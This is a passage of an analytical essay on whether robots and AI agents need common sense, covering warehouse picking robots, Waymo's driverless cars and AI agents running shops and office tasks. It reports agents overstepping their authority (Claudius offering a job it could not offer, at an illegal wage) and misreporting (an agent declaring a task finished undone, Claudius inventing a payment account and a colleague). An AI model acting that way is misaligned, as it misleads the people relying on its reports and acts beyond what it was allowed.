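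Vulcan still leaves many picks to people. 具身志 reports that between January and March 2025, Vulcan succeeded in 4,690 of 5,157 attempts, or 90.9 per cent. But it didn't attempt about 19.4 per cent of requests because its software couldn't find a workable plan, and people took those over. If it attempted all the others, it delivered about 73 of every 100 items requested. Handing an item over to a person can also mean sending the whole rack on another trip.

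Ocado, a British company that builds automated grocery warehouses, publishes the share of goods that its robots pick. Ocado Group (2025) put the share at 30 per cent for its Luton warehouse at the end of the 2024 financial year, and *Half Year Results 2025* (2025) put it at about 40 per cent. In February 2026, Ocado Group reported about 50 per cent at its most advanced warehouse, which it did not name. By that summer it had robotic picking in 14 warehouses, up from 10, according to *Half Year Results 2026* (2026). The share has risen quickly, but it measures the number of items picked, not the variety, so the robots could reach half by picking the easy items that customers buy most often.

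In October 2025 Amazon announced Blue Jay, a system that coordinated several robotic arms at one station. By the following February the company no longer used it in its operations, according to a note added that month to *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon’s latest robotics and AI technology* (Greenawalt, 2025).

Rivière and Denain took a more favourable view of warehouse picking in their survey for Epoch AI. Of the eleven industrial and household tasks they assessed, they rated only this one as in production deployment. They attributed this to a simple task and a stable environment that companies can design around the robot. From interviews with roboticists, they estimated reliability in such warehouses at over 99 per cent, and possibly 99.9.

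Amazon's own counts for Vulcan are much lower. Its stowing robots would succeed only 95.2 per cent of the time even if every attempt that did no harm counted as a success, and they would pass 99 per cent only if damage were the only failure counted. The interviews may also reflect easier work, since the survey's other example is Stretch, a robot that unloads cardboard boxes. Vulcan may have improved since early 2025, but for a robot working in crowded compartments, a count of 100,000 attempts is better evidence than an estimate from interviews.

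### What this means for Autor's argument

Autor was describing the technology of 2014, and the competitions that followed support his description. As a forecast that picking would continue to need people, it would have been wrong about a large part of the work. Robots now have enough of the object recognition and dexterity he listed to handle most types of item at close to human speed, at least on some shelves.

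Environmental control explains Kiva's success better than Vulcan's. Amazon simplified Vulcan's job by giving it a fixed station, good lighting and a person to screen the goods, but the robot still has to work in crowded compartments behind elastic bands, and new products arrive all the time. The catalogue gives only approximate sizes and weights, and often doesn't record an item's shape or how soft it is. Vulcan handles this by learning from examples, measuring what it touches, and using tools unlike a hand. A person stowing a book typically holds back the bands and the other items with one hand and slides the book in with the other. Vulcan does this with a hook, a plank and a pair of conveyor belts. As with the pronoun questions, a narrower method than the human one was enough for much of the task.

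None of this tests whether a robot can work out for itself what needs doing. A customer's order names the item to pick, and software records which compartment it is in. For stowing, engineers wrote down standards that a sensible person might apply unprompted. Every item must be visible from the front, books should have their titles facing out, and heavy items should not go high up. These rules apply to every rack in the building, whereas a household shelf would need different ones for each family. Vulcan wouldn't have to decide where to put bleach, because the person at the conveyor takes out the liquids.

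That person does the part of the job that depends most on unstated details. They check for opened boxes, damage and expired goods, and handle any other problems that turn up. Amazon's Tye Brady defended this division of labour to Fortune (2025), saying that the company wants to automate repetitive work and that "people are amazing at using common sense". But Amazon's choice to give this work to people doesn't show that a machine would fail at it. When one person can keep three robots supplied, Amazon would gain little by replacing that person with a machine that might miss a leaking bottle.

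## Driving on public roads

A person at Amazon's conveyor can remove a leaking bottle before it reaches the robot, but nobody can clear a public road of everything unexpected, such as a mattress or a funeral procession, before a car gets there. In a passage Autor quotes, Michael Polanyi used driving as an example of tacit knowledge and wrote that no "thorough schooling in the theory of the motorcar" could replace a driver's skill.

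Much of a journey takes little judgement, because the car only has to stay in its lane and obey the lights. The argument about common sense concerns the rest. If a ball bounces into the road, a child may be running after it. A van standing in the lane with its back doors open isn't waiting for the lights to change, so there is no point in queuing behind it. Each kind of scene is rare, but there are a great many kinds. A driver can usually handle an unfamiliar one by working out what the people in it are trying to do.

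### A train on invisible tracks

Autor concluded that Google's driverless car of 2014 only looked as flexible as a human driver, and was "more akin to a train running on invisible tracks". The car compared its laser scans with maps on which engineers had marked the exact positions of roads, signals and signs by hand, so it could not drive on an unmapped road. It could brake or steer to avoid other cars and pedestrians. But if the scene differed from the map in some important way, for instance because a police officer was directing traffic in place of a signal, it prompted its human operator to take over.

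He counted the maps as environmental control, even though Google had not altered the streets. Its engineers had interpreted the streets in advance, which left less for the car to interpret.

The project is now Waymo, owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. According to Waymo, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026, 89 per cent of them in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that the total is growing by about 50 million miles a quarter. Herger's *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (2026) reports that in October the company operated 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles in 15 American metropolitan areas. State data for September show about 51,000 driverless rides a day in California alone, but nearly half the miles were driven without a passenger,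 according to Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026).

### Maps, predictions and remote staff

Waymo still uses maps, and it starts in a new city by sending out cars with human drivers to make them. Its cars therefore still rely on the tracks Autor described, but a map covers only what stays in place and can't show whether a pedestrian is about to step off the kerb.

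The cars use neural networks trained on recorded driving to identify vehicles and people in the sensor readings and predict where each will go next. For these tasks, the engineers have relied on machine learning, Autor's alternative to environmental control.

When the software's confidence is low, the car can send a question to a person. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) describes a team of "fleet response" agents who answer these questions. They might confirm that it is safe to cross a junction where the signals are dead, or tell the car to pull over to the kerb after a collision, but the car does the driving.

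In March 2026 Waymo had 70 remote operators, some of them in the Philippines, for about 3,000 cars, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Even if all 70 were on duty at once, each car could have only about 1.4 minutes of a person's attention per hour. That is too little for people to be secretly operating the fleet, the way Tesla's staff operated its robots at the 2024 party. But an operator needs only a few seconds to supply a judgement that the software couldn't make, so the operators' judgement could still be important.

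This is a change from 2014, when the car handed the driving itself over. But Autor's example of the police officer still applies. Firefighters sometimes have to direct a Waymo car with hand signals, according to SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing on behalf of the city's transport and emergency services. If that doesn't work, they talk to the company through the car's outside speaker, and if the company can't move the car remotely, they may have to move it themselves.

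### The crash record

Waymo publishes a running comparison of its crashes with those of human drivers. The table gives some results up to June 2026. The first two rows are calculated from Waymo's percentages.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 |
| Any injury | about 180 | about 1,020 |
| Injury, between vehicles at an intersection | 15 | 404 |
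| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 88 | 169 |
| Injury, involving a pedestrian | 7 | 93 |
| Injury, involving a cyclist | 9 | 65 |

The Waymo column comes from reports that federal rules require the company to file, and counts crashes regardless of fault. The human column comes from police records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles on the same kinds of road in the same counties, excluding freeways. Because some districts are more dangerous than others, the researchers give more weight to the areas where Waymo's cars drive most.

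People don't report every crash to the police, so the comparison assumes that 32 per cent of human injury crashes are missing and adds them back. Without this correction, Waymo would still have had about 74 per cent fewer injury crashes, instead of 82 per cent. The comparison makes no such correction for serious crashes. Waymo's count of three serious crashes is small and could easily have been eight by chance, but eight would still be 86 per cent below the human figure.

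The method has been peer-reviewed more than once. An early study by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues covered 7.14 million miles up to October 2023 and found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 2.80 for human drivers, a reduction of 85 per cent. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by the same group, covered 56.7 million miles. It found 92 per cent fewer pedestrian crashes and 96 per cent fewer crashes at intersections, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. The latest totals are Waymo's own and have not been reviewed, but the company publishes the underlying data so that outsiders can check them. The mileage has grown nearly fortyfold, and the advantage has hardly shrunk.

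The comparison doesn't account for the time of day, although crashes are more frequent late at night, and it covers no cities that get much snow. It also measures Waymo against all drivers in an area, including those who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Waymo has used an attentive, sober driver as a standard in other research, but nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover, so Waymo can't calculate their crash rate.

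The crash figures are strong evidence that driverless cars are safer than the average driver in the cities covered, but much weaker evidence that the cars have common sense. A drunk driver who runs a red light knows what a red light means. A machine that can't get drunk and looks in every direction at once will avoid many such crashes without understanding the scene any better than a person does. The figures also leave out failures that don't involve a collision, such as a car blocking an ambulance because its software can't interpret the situation.

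### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. A human driver may assume that a single dead traffic light is broken. After seeing a few more, and dark shop windows, the driver realises the power is out and expects the next light to be dead too.

Waymo's cars already had a suitable rule for dead traffic lights, which was to treat the junction as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. They crossed more than 7,000 dead signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But in some cases a car sent remote staff a request to confirm that it could go, and waited for the answer. Waymo (2026) told the state regulator that requests began to rise far above normal at about 5 pm and that it suspended the service at about 5.55 pm.

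Long waits build up even if cars send questions only a little faster than staff can answer them. Suppose the staff can answer 20 questions a minute and the cars send 25. After 20 minutes, 100 cars are waiting, and the newest will wait five minutes for its answer, perhaps in the middle of a junction.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Not all of these were at dead signals, and in over 96 per cent of cases the car eventually drove on by itself. But a disabled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another held up a public transport vehicle for 41. The city's emergency dispatchers called the company's hotline 31 times and spent most of the two and a half hours on hold. Firefighters arriving at the burning substation at 2.20 pm had to move a Waymo out of the way, although the company says its cars had no notable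 trouble with dead signals in the first hours.

Some cars also blocked each other. Stanford CIS, a law school centre, observed that clearing such a jam may require moving the cars in a particular order, which is hard if the software and the remote staff treat each car separately.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He is right that the company could have avoided much of the trouble by suspending the service sooner. But it needed so many staff only because the cars kept sending them essentially the same question. As with the bracket on the shelf, whether a question is worth asking depends partly on how much trouble it causes. A question normally causes a wait of a few seconds, but that evening the cars kept sending them even when the wait blocked a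 street.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in such requests and a way to mark a whole region as without power, so that cars there send fewer. This should work, but the company now supplies the inference that a human driver makes from the dark windows. In McCarthy's terms, engineers have added one more phenomenon to those the program takes into account.

### Stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars repeatedly slowed or stopped for school buses in this state, then drove past while the stop arms were still out.

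NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the federal road safety regulator, gives the cause. The software had another sensible rule, to keep out of the way of priority vehicles such as buses. In August the company changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was holding the bus up, and drove on to get out of its way. A person would not make this mistake, because they know that the bus has stopped to let children on or off and isn't trying to move.

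McCarthy's default rules had the same difficulty with unstated exceptions. The recall also shows a risk of learned systems, since a change to the prediction of other vehicles' behaviour broke a response that had worked before.

Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November so that waiting for the bus would take priority, and reported 12 citations and no collisions. By late January, the Austin school district had recorded 23 violations since the start of the school year, including some after the update (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*).

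One of the later cases had a different cause. The software identified the question that mattered, but the remote worker who was there to supply common sense answered it wrongly. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports federal accident investigators' findings on the incident, which happened in Austin on 12 January. A Waymo car stopped for a bus and sent remote staff the question, "Is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered no, although the lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. The car drove past the bus, as did five other vehicles.

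In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had fixed the defect, because most of the incidents had happened after it. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. If so, the fix took several months longer than the company had claimed. Stopping for a school bus seems like one of the easier cases to program, since the law states the rule and the bus signals with flashing lights.

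### A child outside a school

On 23 January 2026, a child ran into the road near her primary school in Santa Monica, California, and a Waymo car hit her. She had minor injuries. Waymo says the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge from behind a stopped vehicle, and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. It also says that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph.

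That comparison covers only reactions, and the car probably reacted better than any person would have. It doesn't show whether a careful driver would have been doing 17 mph there. Other children, a crossing guard and a double-parked car were nearby, and a parent on the school run would see those as reasons to expect a child to run out.

A small difference in speed would have mattered. With constant braking over a fixed distance, the square of the speed falls by a fixed amount, in this case

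17² − 6² = 253

A car that started braking at the same point, and just as hard, would therefore have stopped short of the child if it had been going slower than √253, or about 16 mph. The real sequence was surely less simple, but the calculation shows how a driver who expects the child needs less braking, while a machine that brakes almost instantly needs less foresight, up to a point. NHTSA is investigating how Waymo's cars are meant to behave near schools at the start and end of the school day.

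### Rare for a driver, routine for a fleet

Someone who doubts that driving ever needed common sense can point out that none of these failures caused a serious injury, and that the fleet had far fewer serious crashes in that period than human drivers would have had. Rapaport's standard was whether there are fewer serious accidents, and the cars have met it on the streets where they have been compared with human drivers.

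The size of Waymo's fleet helps to explain how its cars handle rare situations. Suppose a person drives 12,000 miles a year and meets a certain odd situation once in ten years. They have almost no experience of it, so they have to rely on common sense. At the same rate, Waymo's cars would have met it about 2,300 times in 271 million miles. Its engineers can study the recordings, train the software on them and send the result to every car. Many situations that are too rare for one driver to learn from appear often in a fleet's data, so learning from examples can replace much of the reasoning a person would do on the spot.

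This method works badly for events that are rare for the whole fleet. Shared software also makes hundreds of cars likely to be unsure about the same thing at the same moment, whereas when one human driver misjudges a dead traffic light, the driver behind may well judge it correctly. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) remarked that broken traffic lights should be routine for self-driving cars, but the power cut overwhelmed the system by causing so many of them at once.

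The remote staff make it hard to tell how much of the gap has closed, because every crash figure covers the cars and the staff together. Two fleets could have the same crash rate even if one requested help once a day and the other once a year, and only the second would show that the software could drive without help. A better measure would be how often the cars request help per thousand miles, and how often they would have made a mistake without an answer. The Austin case complicates even that measure, because the car might have done better without the answer it received.

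On balance, the record is strong evidence against the view that a machine needs a person's common sense to drive safely in a city, at least where the company has mapped the streets and has staff on call to help. It doesn't support the stronger view that the cars now understand what is happening around them. In the power cut and with the school buses, the cars failed to make an inference that most adults would make without noticing, and engineers added it afterwards.

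San Francisco's agencies are more worried about an earthquake, when gas leaks could start fires and the cars might have to keep clear of unmapped evacuation routes. The blackout setting would help little with that. If the fleet got out of the way before anyone at Waymo told it what kind of emergency it was, that would be much better evidence of common sense than another hundred million ordinary miles.

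## Office work and running a small shop

Office work needs no dexterity, because nearly all of its inputs and outputs are words, numbers and pictures. Developers can build an agent by connecting a language model to email, files and a web browser and running it over many steps towards a goal. An agent's failures are better evidence about judgement than a robot's, because a robot can also fail through clumsiness. If unstated details make work hard to automate, agents should do well only when somebody has written those details down.

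### The shop in Anthropic's lunchroom

In spring 2025 Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a small fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The agent, which staff called Claudius, was told to make a profit by stocking popular products and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It had to decide what to sell, what to charge, when to reorder and how to answer customers.

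Claudius could search the web, send emails, change prices at the checkout and message customers on Slack. It also kept notes, because the shop's full history was too long for its context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, restocked the fridge and secretly acted as the wholesaler. The company charged by the hour for physical work but answered questions for free.

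Claudius did parts of the job well. It quickly found two suppliers of Dutch products when someone asked for Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk, and it started a pre-order service after an employee suggested one. But when customers began asking for tungsten cubes, it quoted prices without finding out what the cubes cost, and sold them at a loss. It passed up an offer of $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, though six cans cost $15 online. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. It also gave discount codes to people who pressed for them and gave some goods away, including a tungsten cube. The shop lost money, most sharply on a large batch of metal cubes.

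Few of these mistakes came from facts Claudius couldn't have known. It could have looked up or asked about the price of tungsten for free, so even a small risk of a loss justified asking. In other cases a customer supplied the missing fact and it made no difference. One pointed out that Claudius was charging $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge that had it for free, but Claudius didn't change the price. Another questioned the 25 per cent discount for Anthropic employees because they made up about 99 per cent of the customers. Claudius agreed and announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

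Anthropic suspected that training Claude to be helpful had made it too willing to give people what they asked for. Granting a ruinous discount is still a failure of common sense under Brachman and Levesque's definition, which concerns using what one knows to reach a practical goal. But giving the agent more context would not fix this failure.

In the oddest episode, on 31 March, Claudius invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee named Sarah. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. This is even harder to blame on missing information, because its instructions stated plainly that it was a digital agent. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode.

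### Checklists and a chief executive

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report, published in December 2025, describes a more successful business. Newer models ran the shop, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and it expanded to New York and London. Weeks with a loss became rare as the second phase went on.

Anthropic had changed the model, the instructions and the tools, so nobody can say exactly how much each change helped. Anthropic counts procedures among the most useful changes. The inventory system now always showed what Claudius had paid for each item. When a customer asked for a new product, Claudius had to research the price and delivery time before replying. Claudius's prices rose and its promised delivery times got longer, but both became realistic. Anthropic compared such checklists to "institutional memory", which saves employees from repeating common mistakes.

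This is close to what Autor called environmental control. People who had watched the first shop fail worked out which facts mattered and arranged for the agent to receive them when it had to make a decision. Claudius, for example, no longer had to identify the cost of a cube as relevant to its price.

Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive to keep Claudius disciplined, but this helped less. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. On some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Both ran on the same underlying model, so Cash had many of the same weaknesses as Claudius.

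Claudius and Cash were also ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for the following January, until an employee told them that an American law of 1958 bans such contracts. Few shopkeepers would have known this, so it is a poor test of common sense. Claudius's response to a report of shoplifting is a better test. It proposed messaging the thieves to demand payment, although nobody knew who they were. It then tried to hire the person who had reported them as a security officer for $10 an hour. It had no authority to make the offer, and the wage was below California's minimum.

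The better profits slightly overstate the improvement. Anthropic says its staff had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals. When Anthropic let reporters at the Wall Street Journal, who were newer to the system, try it, they talked it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), written between the two Anthropic reports, concluded that the company's agents handled smaller tasks well but struggled with long-term planning and general judgement. None had made a meaningful profit, despite regular help from staff.

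### A shop and a café with human staff

In spring 2026 Andon Labs opened a real shop, Andon Market, in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave a Claude-based agent called Luna $100,000 and a credit card. Luna's task was to open a shop and make a profit, which left almost all of a shopkeeper's decisions unspecified.

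Luna filled in much of what its vague instruction left out. It chose the goods, advertised jobs, held about 20 interviews, and arranged rubbish collection and a security system, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). Fortune (2026) notes that the two full-time workers it hired are legally employees of Andon Labs, with guaranteed pay. The shop did open, which counts against the view that agents can't act on a vague instruction.

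It has not made money. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. After five months the balance was $61,186, as The Indian Express' *In a first, AI boss fires human employee in US for* (2026) reports. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) puts the shop's revenue at about $20,000 and the cost of running the AI at about the same. If the revenue went into the balance, the shop's spending was

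100,000 + 20,000 − 61,186 = 58,814 dollars

Five months' rent comes to $37,500. Together with the AI bill, that would leave about $1,300 for stock and two people's wages. Andon Labs is presumably paying some bills separately, which would make the true loss larger than the fall in the balance.

Luna's shop lost money in its first five months, but new shops often do, and nobody ran a similar one next door with a human manager, so the loss doesn't show that Luna is a worse shopkeeper than a person. Its individual decisions are more informative. Luna charged $48 for a history of the atomic bomb that normally sells for $25, and it ordered too many candles, according to the title of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). It also repeatedly mistook a built-in electrical cover in photographs of the floor for a loose coaster and asked a clerk, Felix Carson,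 to pick it up, whereas a new employee might make that mistake once.

Carson also ignores some instructions to check things in the back room because he doesn't want to leave the shop floor unattended. Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?* reports that when another worker went out during a shift, Luna sent an urgent message that the shop could not be empty of staff "even for a few minutes". Luna apparently did not apply the same rule when it sent its only clerk to the stockroom. In an interview that Slashdot quotes, Carson said it was almost as if he were running the shop himself, alongside "an AI that has a checklist". He still called Luna a decent manager and praised its flexibility about time off.

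Luna's memory failure showed most clearly in its handling of lateness. After Andon Labs asked whether the shop had any basic rules for staff, Luna wrote a handbook. Under it, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days could lead to a written warning, and further ones to dismissal. The handbook then dropped out of Luna's working memory. One employee came in late for 17 of 23 shifts, once opening the shop 68 minutes late on a Sunday, and Luna excused each late arrival as it came up.

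Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for the handbook. Luna found it and proposed a verbal warning, since it had no record of an earlier formal step. A staff member then told Luna that there had already been several offline conversations about lateness, and asked whether the employee was really the right fit. Luna recommended dismissal only after this, and people at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Lukas Petersson, a founder of the company, admitted that the staff member had asked "a leading question". Accounts differ on some details. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, says that Luna had been giving warnings for months and ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, while Andon Labs says the model was Claude Opus 4.8.

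Luna therefore lacked two pieces of context for different reasons. It couldn't have known about the unrecorded conversations, though a human manager in the shop would probably have taken part in them. The handbook was in its own files, but it didn't look there. A newer model didn't solve this. In July, with Luna running on Claude Fable 5, an employee announced a half-hour delay and then opened the shop 91 minutes late. News Anyway reports that Luna logged the incident as "no issue".

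Petersson says a human boss would have acted much sooner. Some of the delay may have come from leniency more than from forgetting, because etailment reports that more ruthless models made more money in the company's tests. It also reports that Andon Labs had to step in several times when Luna overlooked employment law and the staff didn't notice.

Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm in April 2026, run by an agent called Mona that uses Google's Gemini. Willison (2026) relays in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, so Mona ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones for the fresh sandwiches. The baristas put such purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf where customers could see them.

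The argument about common sense predicts these mistakes. No instruction would mention that canned tomatoes make a poor filling for a fresh sandwich, because people know this from experience. The same model would very likely have answered correctly if asked directly whether they do. The café took in more than $5,700 in its first weeks but had less than $5,000 of its original budget left, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026).

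### Tests that supply the context and tests that don't

Each shop is a single case with no human comparison. Researchers have also tested agents on large sets of office tasks, and the sets differ in how much context they supply. A team based mainly at Carnegie Mellon University published TheAgentCompany in December 2024. OpenAI published GDPval in September 2025, and the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI published the Remote Labor Index a month later.

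| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | TheAgentCompany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320 tasks written by professionals in 44 occupations | 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay | 175 tasks in a simulated software company |
| What the agent receives | A detailed request and any files it needs | The client's brief and files | A request, with other details in company records or known to simulated colleagues |
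| Grading | Experts compare the result with a professional's, without knowing which is which | People judge whether a reasonable client would accept the result | Mostly programs, which check each stage of the task |
| Best score at launch | 47.6% as good or better (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% accepted (Manus) | 24.0% completed (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |

GDPval supplies the most context. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its tasks and included in each request what a capable outsider would need to know. OpenAI reported a score of 70.9 per cent for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83 per cent for GPT-5.4 the following March. Ties count in the model's favour, so a model exactly as good as the professionals would score somewhat above 50 per cent, a level the best models have passed on tasks of this kind.

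OpenAI also tested GPT-5 on requests with missing context. It cut them to 42 per cent of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where in the files to find the data or what format the reader expected, and GPT-5 did worse. This is unusually direct evidence for the claim about context, because only the explanation of the work changed. The test doesn't show how much worse a human professional would have done with the same short requests, and GPT-5 is now an old model.

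The Remote Labor Index is weaker evidence for the claim than it looks. Manus, an agent from a start-up of the same name, scored 2.5 per cent, producing acceptable work for 6 of the 240 projects. But the freelancers had worked from the same briefs, and the researchers had excluded projects that required talking to the client, so missing context can't explain much of the gap. The projects took people almost 29 hours on average, and many involved video, 3D models or architecture. The agents handed in damaged files, unfinished work, a video lasting seconds instead of minutes, and a house that changed its appearance from one view to the next. An agent that can't draw a house consistently would fail even if the brief said the house should stay the same, which a client wouldn't need to mention.

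TheAgentCompany comes closest to testing whether an agent can find context for itself. The agent has to search the company's documents, code and project records, and message colleagues played by other language models. A task's score is

score = ½ × (points earned ÷ points available) + ½ × F

where F is 1 if the agent finishes the whole task and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that earns four points out of five therefore gets 40 per cent, which stops it from collecting high marks for work that nobody could use. Gemini 2.5 Pro later raised the completion rate to 30.3 per cent.

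Some of the failures were social. One agent asked a colleague whom it should introduce itself to next, got a name, and declared the task finished without contacting that person. Another couldn't find the colleague it needed on the company's chat system, so it gave a different user that colleague's name. A person would know that the renamed user was still someone else. Other agents failed because they couldn't close a pop-up window, which isn't a failure of common sense. The scores come from models of 2024 and early 2025, so they are weak evidence of what an agent could do in such a company now.

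### Untidy tasks and unwritten knowledge

The research organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues checked whether their tasks were unrealistically tidy. They rated the longer ones on 16 features that make real work messy, such as surroundings that change during the task, irreversible mistakes, and the lack of a clear standard for success. For tasks of the same length, each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points.

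That is a large effect, but models had been improving about as fast on the messier tasks as on the tidier ones. If messiness were a barrier the current approach could not pass, progress on the messier tasks should have stalled. However, the tasks covered only a narrow range of messiness. The average task had about 3 of the 16 features and none had more than 8, while Kwa and colleagues estimated that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15.

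METR also measured how much context helps people by giving several problems from its own software to outside contractors, who were skilled programmers but new to the code. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The agents' success matched what METR would have expected from the contractors' times, not the maintainers'. A model that can do ten hours of a newcomer's work may therefore save an experienced employee only an hour or two.

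METR's trial with experienced developers, published in July 2025, supports the same conclusion. Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects to which they had contributed for an average of five years. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI tools, mostly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers expected AI to save them 24 per cent of their time, and afterwards believed that it had saved 20 per cent. In fact, they took 19 per cent longer when they could use it.

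Becker, Rush and colleagues, who ran the trial, listed unwritten knowledge of the projects as one likely reason. Developers knew which old behaviour other users depended on and which kinds of change the maintainers would reject, but the model lacked this information. One developer said the AI acted like a new contributor to the project. But the trial didn't isolate this factor. The projects were also large, and the developers were fast without help, spent time checking suggestions and rejected more than half of them.

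A smaller METR study from August 2025 shows the difference between stated and unstated standards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from such projects, and its code passed the projects' automatic tests in 38 per cent of cases. None of the code was ready to use, as even the code that passed lacked things such as adequate tests, documentation or tidy formatting. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix the code that passed. Some of these requirements were in the projects' guidelines, so the model had partly failed to follow rules it could have read.

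In February 2026 METR reported on a later trial with newer tools. Developers from the first trial finished tasks in an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, and new recruits in 4 per cent less, but both estimates were uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect. METR thought the estimates probably understated the benefit, since many developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. So the slowdown of early 2025 has probably gone, even for people with years of unwritten knowledge about their projects.

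### Context built up on the job

Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur who helped create what became Google Docs, is among those who argue that workers are valuable largely because they build up context on the job. A new employee may be as clever as a colleague who has been there for two years, but doesn't know which customer always pays late, why the team abandoned last year's plan, or what the boss means by "soon". On this view, a model that starts each task afresh has the new employee's disadvantage every time, however capable it is.

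The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes a similar argument in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025). He asks readers to imagine teaching the saxophone to a student who makes one attempt and leaves. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play well at once. No set of notes would be good enough, because people learn an instrument by adjusting as they practise. Patel thinks language models improve at a user's particular work in much the same unsatisfactory way, when the user writes better instructions.

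Playing the saxophone takes tacit knowledge, so the comparison fits some office work better than the rest. An editor may not be able to explain how to recognize a magazine's style, but an employee can write down which customer pays late. Critics of Newman and Patel reply that companies have already recorded much of what an employee learns, in emails, meeting notes and old drafts. A model with a long enough context window could read more of these records in an hour than a new employee reads in months, and it could keep its own notes on whatever they leave out.

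Andon Market only partly supports this reply. Notes and records improved the second phase of Project Vend, and Luna changed its recommendation as soon as it read the handbook. But someone had to tell Luna to look, which is a smaller form of the relevance problem. A long context window would have helped by keeping the handbook in view, but it wouldn't have included conversations that took place offline. It also might not have changed the outcome with Claudius, which went back to offering a discount just after reading why it made no sense.

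Companies can record more of what happens, and will have a reason to if agents become useful enough, but the model still has to use those records well. One test of Newman's argument would be to give an agent the complete records of a real job and compare its work in the first week with its work in the sixth month. If it improved as much as a new employee does, whether through notes or further training, the argument would lose most of its force.

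Agents still need human help even at AI companies, whose staff know how to use them. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built what it calls an automated research intern, which does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and direct the work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. The figure leaves out failed tasks and doesn't show what the people contributed. They may have supplied a missing fact, corrected an error or only approved the next step, and these would count very differently for the argument about context.

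### Limits that nobody stated

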